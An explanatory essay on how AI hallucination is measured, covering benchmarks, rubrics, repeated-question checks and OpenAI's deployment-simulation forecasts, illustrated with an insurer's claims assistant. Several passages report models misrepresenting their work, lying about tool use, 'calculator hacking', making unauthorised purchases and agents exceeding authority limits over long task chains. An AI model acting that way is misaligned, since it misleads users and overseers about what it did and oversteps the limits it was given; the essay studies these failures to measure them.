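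The usual response is to make the test harder, but then new scores can't be compared with old ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises an Anthropic test of how honestly models deal with questions that rest on a false premise. Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0%, but Anthropic had made the test harder, so this score isn't comparable with those in its earlier reports. Anthropic also gave scores on the harder version for two older models, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Testing older models on the new version allows them to be compared with newer ones, as long as the developer still has access to the older models.

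An insurer can still use a saturated suite to catch regressions, such as when a new model fails a question about an invented policy exclusion that every recent model passed.

### Training to the test

Developers can raise a score without training on the actual questions. They might train a model on thousands of imitations of a suite's questions, or teach it to say "I can't find that term" whenever a word looks unusual. The second approach would improve its PhantomBench score, but the model would also give that answer to people asking about real rare diseases.

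Developers ought to do some training on known failures. If customers keep flagging invented exclusions, the insurer's supplier should train the assistant to stop inventing them, and a better score on such cases would then be deserved. The training has worked if the assistant also stops inventing deadlines and discounts that weren't in the training examples. Several of the alignment tests in the Astra card date from after the model had finished training, so they are better evidence of whether improvements extend beyond the training examples.

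Developers also choose which results to publish. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's listed hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2% by the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Depending on when someone read the page, Sol's rate was about three times Astra's or nearly five times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run.

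A variation of a few points matters a lot when the rate is 4%. It can also tempt developers to run a test several times and publish the best result. If the standard error of one run is one percentage point, the best of five runs will on average look about 1.2 points better than a typical run. Forlini's article doesn't show that OpenAI did this with the hallucination rate, and the figure OpenAI returned to was the less flattering one. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives almost no details about the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions.

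### What the suites are good for

Hard questions can quickly reveal kinds of failure that an audit might take years to encounter. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool isn't available. On an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of its final responses, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. An audit would reveal this problem only if the search tool broke during the audited month and the records showed the outage.

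Results by question type can also inform decisions by showing differences that an average would hide. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but only about 30% fewer on OpenAI's other two sets. An insurer considering Luna should give more weight to the first figure, but should still test the model on insurance questions.

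Suites are especially good for comparing two versions of the same system, because both can answer the same questions. The insurer's assistant hallucinated on 60 of the engineers' 200 difficult claims. Suppose a new version gets 20 of those 60 right but fails on 4 claims that the old version got right, so it hallucinates on 44. If the two versions had faced separate sets of 200 claims, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. Testing both on the same claims shows that only 24 results changed, 20 of them for the better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 650.

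The 4 new failures are regressions, and the engineers should read those letters first. The engineers could find them only because the suite included claims that the old version had handled correctly. If the suite had contained only the 60 old failures, they would have seen the failure rate fall from 100% to 67%, with no sign that anything had got worse.

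## How systems are tested on complex scenarios

The insurer's assistant hallucinated in 60 of the engineers' 200 difficult claims, which included overlapping policies, missing documents and misleading descriptions of the damage. The engineers can't tell from that total whether the missing documents or the overlapping policies caused the hallucinations, and the two problems need different fixes. To find out, they have to vary one source of complexity at a time.

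### One claim in eight versions

Suppose the engineers write 100 simple claims about burst pipes. In each, the customer sends one message, the file contains a three-page policy and a plumber's report, and the claims database works. The assistant has to decide whether the policy covers the damage, then draft a letter. The engineers then make seven more versions of every claim, each with one change.

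| Dimension | What the engineers change | What a sound letter does | Hallucinations in 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Grants the claim | 2 |
| Number of turns | The customer corrects the date of the leak in a sixth message | Uses the corrected date | 4 |
| Amount of evidence | The policy is 300 pages long | Grants the claim under the same clause | 5 |
| Dependent steps | The payment depends on the deductible, which depends on when the cover began | Gets all three right | 7 |
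| Ambiguous instructions | The customer has two open claims and asks about "the kitchen one", but both concern the kitchen | Asks which claim the customer means | 9 |
| Conflicting evidence | A loss adjuster's report blames a slow leak | Reports the disagreement | 12 |
| Broken tool | The claims database returns an error | Says that the policy's status is unconfirmed | 24 |
| Missing evidence | The plumber's report is gone | Says that the cause is unknown | 31 |

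If the engineers had mixed the seven harder versions in equal parts and reported a single hallucination rate for "complex claims", it would have been 13%. If a new model then cut the rate from 24% to 3% when the database is down, but doubled it from 12% to 24% when two reports conflict, the combined rate would fall only to 12%, and the engineers would see almost no change. With separate results, they would know that they no longer need to worry much about outages and should send conflicting reports to an employee.

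Changing one thing at a time misses failures that appear only when changes are combined. The assistant might handle a corrected date and a 300-page policy separately, but fail to use the correction when it has to read all 300 pages. Testing every pair of the seven changes would take 21 more versions of each claim, and testing every combination would take 128 versions in all. The engineers could start with the pairs they expect to see in real claims.

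### HalluHard: follow-up questions and cited sources

Public benchmarks rarely separate the dimensions this clearly. HalluHard, whose grader opens web pages and PDFs, combines long conversations, obscure subjects and a requirement to cite sources. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They took most of the legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' study. Half of the questions on research papers concern papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half concern papers with more than 1,000.

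A test conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two follow-ups, which a second language model writes one at a time in the role of the user. The tested model receives the whole conversation at each turn and must cite a source for each factual claim.

The grader samples up to five cited claims from each response. For each claim, it checks that the source exists as cited and that its text supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one response included the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that don't change over time. A grader that checked only whether the paper exists would have passed the claim.

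To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three fields with citations, which gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. In programming, the grader instead checks for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and the whole response fails if it contains even one.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
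| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were the two best models in the February 2026 paper. The newest models it covers date from December 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparisons within the table are still informative. The last column is hard to interpret because it averages three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

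The effect of web search also varied by field, which the average does not show. Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse with it in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it in programming.

On research questions, search was better at preventing invented sources than invented content. The share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose source didn't support them fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Claude Opus 4.5's share of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT cited more research papers. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read,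 which suits a general reader but is less useful to a scientist who needs the original paper.

### Do models get worse as a conversation goes on?

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 34 of 166 (20%) did. For most of the other models they checked, the share was below 10%.

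Models do repeat their mistakes, but this may not be the main reason for the rise. Fan and colleagues told the model playing the user to ask specific follow-up questions, so the third question in a legal conversation is probably narrower than the first and might be harder even in a new conversation. In programming, hallucination rates fell from turn to turn. The researchers explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something, then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention. Narrower questions may therefore raise the rate in one field and lower it in another, regardless of the number of turns.

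The insurer's engineers could separate the two effects by asking the third question in three settings: after the assistant's own earlier answers, after corrected versions of those answers, and in a new conversation that includes the necessary background. If the assistant does badly only after its own answers, its earlier mistakes are the cause.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce hallucination. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at all three settings tested. Models that reason longer also tend to write longer answers with more claims and references, each of which could be wrong.

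Fan and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of evidence separately, with 350 short questions. Some concerned invented artworks and papers, and others used the same wording to ask about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. Perhaps a model has just enough information about an obscure painting to produce a guess instead of abstaining. A suite made up only of questions about invented things, as PhantomBench mostly is, could therefore underestimate how often a model hallucinates.

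### HalluWorld: truth by construction

A grader that searches the web can miss evidence or misread it. Testing in a simulated world mostly avoids this problem, because the correct answers come from the software that runs the world. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses three such worlds: a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods (839 questions), chess positions (350 questions), and records of command-line sessions from software projects (529 questions).

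For each world, the researchers specify what is true, what the model can see and which source it should trust when two disagree. They can then change one of these at a time. For example, they can hide a room from the model without changing what is in it, or add a sign that contradicts what the model sees.

The questions require different abilities. The table shows how often GPT-5.5, with reasoning, answered each kind incorrectly.

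| What the question requires | Grid | Chess | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reading off what is visible | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory: tracking what happened earlier | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Causal reasoning: predicting or explaining the effect of an action | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty: recognising that the evidence is insufficient | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
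| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

The overall rates for the grid and the command line are almost the same, but the kinds of error are different. In the grid, GPT-5.5 was bad at predicting things like which tiles a flood would leave passable, but it almost always recognised when it couldn't know something. In the command-line sessions, it was good at cause and effect but gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that had no definite answer. A likely reason is that the model has to notice that a fact is missing from a session tens of thousands of characters long.

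Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models have nearly solved perception. This is true of GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning got 22.7% of the perception questions about chess wrong. Some of those questions are about whether a piece is defended, which takes more than identifying the pieces and their squares.

In one level of the grid used in the sign experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with one, although the notice was accurate. This suggests that even a correct summary in a prompt can increase false answers, so the insurer's engineers should test a policy summary before adding one to the top of each file.

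A wrong prediction about a flood also may not count as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, from their definition, whereas HalluWorld counts any false answer. Under the definition used here, a hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as established, whatever the cause. HalluWorld requires short answers in a fixed format, such as a number or "yes", so a model can't reply "probably dry". Some of the 25.3% may be guesses that GPT-5.5 would have marked as guesses in ordinary prose.

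### When the right answer is to admit a limit

In several versions of the burst-pipe claim, a sound letter has to say that something is unknown. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a small September 2026 test of this ability by a company that runs a marketplace for AI agents. The test uses 42 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair differ by one row. For example, one page gives the current price of a product and the other doesn't. Both show a decoy, such as an old price. The model has to extract the current price from the first page and return an empty field for the second.

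When the prompt told models to leave missing fields empty and not to guess, the 16 models made up 20.2% of the missing values. Without that instruction, they made up 70.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 6 of 36 values with the instruction and 30 of 36 without it. Each model had only one run under each condition, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little, but the overall gap is too large to be explained by chance. A hallucination rate for missing evidence should therefore be reported with the exact prompt.

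The longer a document is, the harder it is to establish that something is absent from it. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) used 204 questions to test whether models invent a figure that a long document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. As with PhantomBench, these scores are more informative alongside results for figures that the document does contain.

One OpenAI test gives the model a broken search tool, so it can't look up the information it needs. In the first published results, GPT-5.6 Sol's final responses failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. After what OpenAI describes as slight updates to its tests, the rates were 77.8% and 1.6%, a ratio of about 49. The two rates are more informative than either ratio, because ratios become unstable when one rate is close to zero. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions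 it uses in its own products to discourage such omissions, so 77.8% is not the rate that a ChatGPT user would see during an outage.

Not every failure on this test is a hallucination. A model that answers correctly from memory and doesn't mention the search tool has left out something important, but it hasn't necessarily said anything false. If it writes "I checked the latest figures online", it has made a false claim. The test counts both as failures, so an auditor would have to separate them to calculate a hallucination rate.

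OpenAI's test of deception in programming is closer to a hallucination test. It counts misleading final reports, such as false claims that the model completed an action or checked its work. OpenAI selected the tasks to elicit dishonesty, and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times Astra's.

When instructions are ambiguous, an AI system should often ask a question before acting. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with unclear instructions and easily confused items. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave the model a policy on when to ask for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The test measured wrong actions rather than false statements, but the same uncertainty could lead the insurer's assistant to write a confident letter about the wrong kitchen.

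### Scoring with a rubric

Grading a long answer to a doctor's question is much harder than checking whether a response mentions a broken tool, because the answer can be good or bad in many ways at once. Testers often use a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of responses to clinicians, uses one. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, physicians develop the rubrics for OpenAI's health tests. The criteria cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and whether the response recommends medical care when it should.

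Suppose the insurer writes a rubric for its letters, with 5 points for the right decision, 3 for the right clause, 3 for mentioning that the plumber's report is missing and 2 for the appeal deadline. A letter loses 5 points if it cites an invented clause. One letter meets all four criteria but also cites an invented clause, so it gets 13 − 5 = 8 points. Another gets the decision and the clause right but doesn't mention the missing report or the deadline, so it gets 5 + 3 = 8 points. Both score 62%, but only the first contains a hallucination. Rubric scores are useful for judging overall quality, but they can't replace a separate count of hallucinations.

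Rubrics also tend to reward length, because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. A developer could raise a model's score by making it ramble. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores. On HealthBench Professional, the formula is

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000)/500,

with length in characters. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 and an average length of 3,185 characters, which gives 64.7. GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 64.1 and an average length of 3,228, which gives 60.5. Because the responses were about equally long, the adjustment barely affects the gap between the two models.

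Response length matters more on the older HealthBench, where the penalty is 2.99 points per 500 characters. GPT-5.6 Terra had a raw score of 58.7 to Sol's 55.6, but its responses were about 30% longer. After the length adjustment, both score 57.0. Whether Terra is better than Sol therefore depends on how large the penalty should be, and a busy doctor might set it higher than a worried patient would.

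OpenAI thinks the older HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling for leading models, even though Astra's adjusted score is only 58.3 out of 100. A ceiling can be this low if physicians disagree about what a good response contains, or if the grader misapplies some of the criteria. OpenAI's main evidence is that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other health tests much better than gains on the older HealthBench have. Astra also beat Sol by 4.2 points on the Professional version but only 1.3 on the older one. But Astra gained 3.5 points on the Hard version of the older test, so scores on that version may still have some room to rise.

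Even the Astra figures needed a correction. OpenAI revised them about three weeks after publication because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly.

### Finishing the task and telling the truth

Many tests of complex work measure only whether the system completed the task. The engineers could go back to their 200 difficult claims and also check the assistant's decisions.

| | Right decision | Wrong decision | Total |
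|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Hallucination | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The assistant made the right decision in 75% of the claims and avoided hallucinations in 70%, but did both in only 60%. A manager who looked only at the success rate would overlook 30 letters in which the assistant reached the right decision with the help of a false statement.

How much the two measures overlap depends on the work. If a programming assistant calls a function that doesn't exist, the program will usually crash, so testing whether the program works will also catch the hallucination. But a letter can cite an exclusion that doesn't exist without causing any such failure that would reveal the error.

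Abstentions need their own category. If the plumber's report is missing and the assistant passes the claim to an employee, it has done the right thing without finishing the letter. A test that gives credit only for finished letters would count this as a failure.

### Eight successes in a row

A system that succeeds at a task once may fail it the next time. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

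But a success rate of 90% can come from very different mixtures of tasks:

| Success rates behind the 90% average | Average chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

The insurer can tell which row is closest by running each claim several times. If the same tenth of the claims always fails, engineers can look for what those claims have in common, and employees can handle such claims until the problem is fixed. If every claim fails one time in ten, no group of letters is safe to send without checking.

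Even on easy tasks, models succeed less often when they have to get several attempts right instead of one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four. The best five models succeeded on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% when all four attempts in a family had to succeed. If failures were independent, single-attempt rates of 96% to 98% would give rates of 85% to 92% for all four, which accounts for most of the drop. When one success in four was enough, all five models scored 100%, so a developer who reports the best of several attempts can make an unreliable model look perfect.

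Long chains of tasks have a similar effect. OpenAI tested "dots", agents built on GPT-6 Astra that keep working over long periods, on sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without notice. The agents moderately exceeded those limits, for example by carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of sequences of seven tasks and 19.7% of sequences of twelve. If the risk per task were constant, the rate for the longer sequences would be about 14%. The agents may become less careful as a sequence goes on, although chance could explain part of the difference.

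### The same question on Sunday and Monday

People who use a chatbot usually ask a question once, so they can't see how much the answer varies. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been putting the same questions to leading models every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which it published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks. Full Fact's staff compared several chatbots' repeated responses with benchmark answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

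Many of the responses were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But answers to the same question sometimes changed from day to day, and Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies. One model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other errors were more consistent, with some chatbots presenting outdated information as current or describing a rule from one UK nation as if it applied across the UK.

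Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. This is a good standard only while the facts stay the same. A chatbot that still gives a rule after the government has changed it is consistent but wrong, so Full Fact scores timeliness and factual accuracy separately.

Asking the questions daily also can't show why an answer changed. The model may have chosen different words by chance, the company may have updated it overnight, or a web search may have returned a different page. Asking each question ten times on the same day would help, because variation within a day can't come from an overnight update. Testing for more days doesn't make up for having only 22 questions.

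### Finding complex cases in the logs

Test builders may choose complications that customers rarely encounter. The insurer can look for real complex cases in its decision records, but a random sample will contain few of them. Suppose 5% of claims have conflicting evidence, 3% lack an important document and 1% arrive while the database is down. If these problems are independent, only one or two of the month's 100,000 letters will have all three. An auditor who checks 1,000 random letters a month would find about one every five and a half years.

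It is quicker to search the records, which are easy to filter by the number of messages, the length of the retrieved documents and the error codes from tool calls. The auditors can then draw a random sample from each group and weight the results by the group's size, as they did with complaints. Outages need extra care because a month's failures may all come from one afternoon when a storm brought in an unusual set of claims.

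Software can't detect some complications from the decision record. No field marks a customer's request as ambiguous, so a person or an AI grader has to read the messages. Conflicting evidence is even harder to spot if the assistant never retrieved the second report, because the record then looks like a simple claim with a single source. The auditor has to check the insurer's main files to see what was missing.

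Complex cases may also be rare in the logs because people keep them away from the assistant. The insurer may send large claims straight to specialists, employees may keep back claims they know the assistant handles badly, and customers may give up on it and phone instead. If the insurer later lets the assistant handle every claim, the assistant will receive many more complex cases than the old logs contain.

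If the insurer selects records by features such as a database error, it will see the claims that the assistant handled well as well as those it got wrong. Searching for complaints and corrected letters would mostly find the errors.

A decision record that contains a hallucination can become a new test. For example, if an assistant invented a policy date while the database was down, engineers can restore the stored documents and run the same claim 20 times with the database working and 20 times without it. If the invented date appears only when the database is down, the outage is the likely cause. If it appears equally often in both sets, the engineers should check the policy text or the prompt instead.

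## From a test score or an old log to a forecast of errors in use

The insurer plans to replace the model behind its assistant and wants to know how often the new version will hallucinate in its first month. An audit found hallucinations in 1.2% of March's letters, but the old version drafted all of those. On the engineers' 200 difficult claims, the old version hallucinated on 30% and the new one on 22%.

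A forecast that assumes a fixed ratio between test score and error rate in use could easily be wrong. The old version's test score was 25 times its rate in use, and dividing the new score by 25 gives a forecast of 0.9%. Suppose claims as difficult as the engineers' make up 1% of real ones. Under the old version they contributed 0.3 percentage points to the 1.2%, and ordinary claims contributed the other 0.9. If the new version is better only at difficult claims, they will contribute 0.22 points instead of 0.3, and its rate will be about 1.1%.

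A forecast from a test score can rest on three premises:

- The test cases are like the cases in use, and occur in the same proportions.
- The model behaves the same way when someone is testing it.
- The ratio between the test score and the rate in use stays the same from one model to the next.

If the first two premises are true, the score is the forecast. If the test's builder chose hard cases, the first premise is false, and the forecast depends on the ratio.

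An old log contains questions from actual use, but the answers came from an earlier model. Deployment simulation has the new model answer the recorded questions. Williams and colleagues used this method to forecast the behavior of OpenAI's models and compared the forecasts with what the models did after release, so their study offers evidence on all three premises.

### Old conversations, new replies

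The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. AI graders with fixed instructions label the replies, and the share of replies in each category becomes the forecast.
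5. After the release, the same graders label replies that the new model wrote for real users.

Say a user asked GPT-5.2 when a museum opened, got an answer and then asked about tickets. If the researchers sample the message about tickets, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to that point, including GPT-5.2's answer, and writes only the next reply. The replay therefore can't show GPT-5.4 building on its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

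The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all reasoning versions. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or sexual material that OpenAI disallows, and most of the others concerned deceiving or misleading the user. The researchers fixed the main GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but made those for earlier models in retrospect.

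Two simpler forecasting methods served as comparisons for the simulation. One uses each rate from the previous model as the forecast for the new one. The other uses scores on OpenAI's hard prompts, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These scores were available for only nine categories, all disallowed content.

### Right about large changes, no better than "no change" overall

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

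Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Excluding these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two.

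The simulation did worse against the assumption of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true. A test found no evidence that the simulation was better (*p* = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation's forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to foresee large changes, but selecting those categories favors the simulation, because "no change" is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. Developers also don't know before a release which categories they will be.

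The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. Any sensible forecast would correlate well with the real rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

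The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the comparison of 92% (12 of 13) with 54% (7 of 13), but not the failure to beat a forecast of "no change". Its opening summary also leaves out that the comparison covers only large changes.

Still, a forecast of no change gives developers no warning when errors become more common. GPT-5.2 misrepresented its tool use, for example by inventing search results, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 207. A developer would want to know about a tripling before release, even if other forecasts in the same batch were poor.

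### Two preregistrations and two corrections

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts and analysis plan on 6 March 2026, which they say was before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, without changing the categories, hypotheses or scoring. GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so both sets of forecasts were blind.

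After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One was in the calculation of the hard-prompt forecasts, and correcting it made that rival method stronger. The other was a copying error. GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was registered as 74 per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 267.7. The "no change" forecast used GPT-5.2's rate to predict GPT-5.4's, which turned out to be 322.3, so the error made that forecast look wrong by a factor of 4.4 when it was wrong by a factor of only 1.2. The simulation's forecast of 127.2 was wrong by a factor of 2.5, so correcting the error turned this category from a win for the simulation into a loss.

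| Version of the forecasts | Closer than "no change" | *p* | Closer than hard prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers disclosed both corrections, which counted against their own method. They made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they warn readers not to treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The method's advantage over hard prompts is probably real but smaller than it looked in April. No version shows an overall advantage over "no change".

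### Sixty times too high, or twelve hundred

Data from the same study can show whether a hard test overstates failure rates by a constant factor. Each ratio below is GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts divided by its failure rate in use.

| Disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
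| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single conversion factor fits these figures. Dividing every score by 60 would overestimate violent content twentyfold. The test scores also put the two categories in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as violent content. A hard test doesn't always give an upper limit either, as the last two rows show. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still helped with it in about one reply in 9,000 in use.

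A separate factor for each category would be better, but it can change between models. For hate, the ratio was about 1,000 for GPT-5, 420 for GPT-5.1, 120 for GPT-5.2 and 150 for GPT-5.4. For violence, it was steadier, between 800 and 1,300.

Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the test scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's real rate from its test score. This worked fairly well for harassment, where the forecast of 47.6 per 100,000 was closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the simulation's 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 and the real rate was 11.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the line is of little use when the test score is zero.

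All of these ratios concern disallowed content, where the usual failure is to comply with a request the model should refuse, so they don't show how much a hard hallucination test overstates the error rate in use. The ratio for hallucinations might be more stable, since people ask factual questions all the time and seldom ask for extremist propaganda. But in OpenAI's figures for deceptive responses, the ratio between high-risk and general traffic rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in one model generation, which gives little reason to expect stability.

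### Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty

Several of the study's other categories are closer to hallucination. One is concealing uncertainty, which means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. Another is misrepresenting work, which means claiming to have finished a task or answered a question when that isn't true. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
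|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Misrepresented work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Predicting no change would have been more accurate than the forecasts in four of these five categories, all except lies about tools. The forecast for fabricated facts implied that they would fall by half from GPT-5.2's rate in use, but they rose by a fifth. For concealed uncertainty, the forecast implied a rise of almost 40%, but the rate barely changed.

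Fabricated facts hurt the simulation more in the overall comparison than any other category. Without them, its average score would have been better than that of "no change". It would be wrong to exclude a category because the forecast was bad, but the difference shows how much the overall result for 20 categories can depend on one.

None of the 20 categories covers plain mistakes, which are probably the most common kind of hallucination. OpenAI measured such mistakes for GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, a method much like a replay. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of such a figure with the mistakes a model made after its release.

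### Replaying the old model as well

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with what it had originally done. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this.

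The insurer can use the same check. Suppose it replays the old version on March's claims and finds hallucinations in 0.8% of the drafts, but the audit found them in 1.2% of the real ones. The replay is missing some cause of hallucinations, perhaps outages of the claims database. If the new version hallucinates in 0.4% of replayed drafts, the insurer could report that figure or correct it to 0.4/0.8 × 1.2% = 0.6%. The correction assumes that the replay understates both versions' rates by the same factor. For GPT-5.4's nine categories of disallowed content, the same correction would have reduced the average error only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

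For this reason, OpenAI now compares one simulation with another. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work about 30% less often. The rates in OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.5 differed from that model's real rates by a median factor of 1.5 for this kind of misbehaviour and 1.2 for disallowed content.

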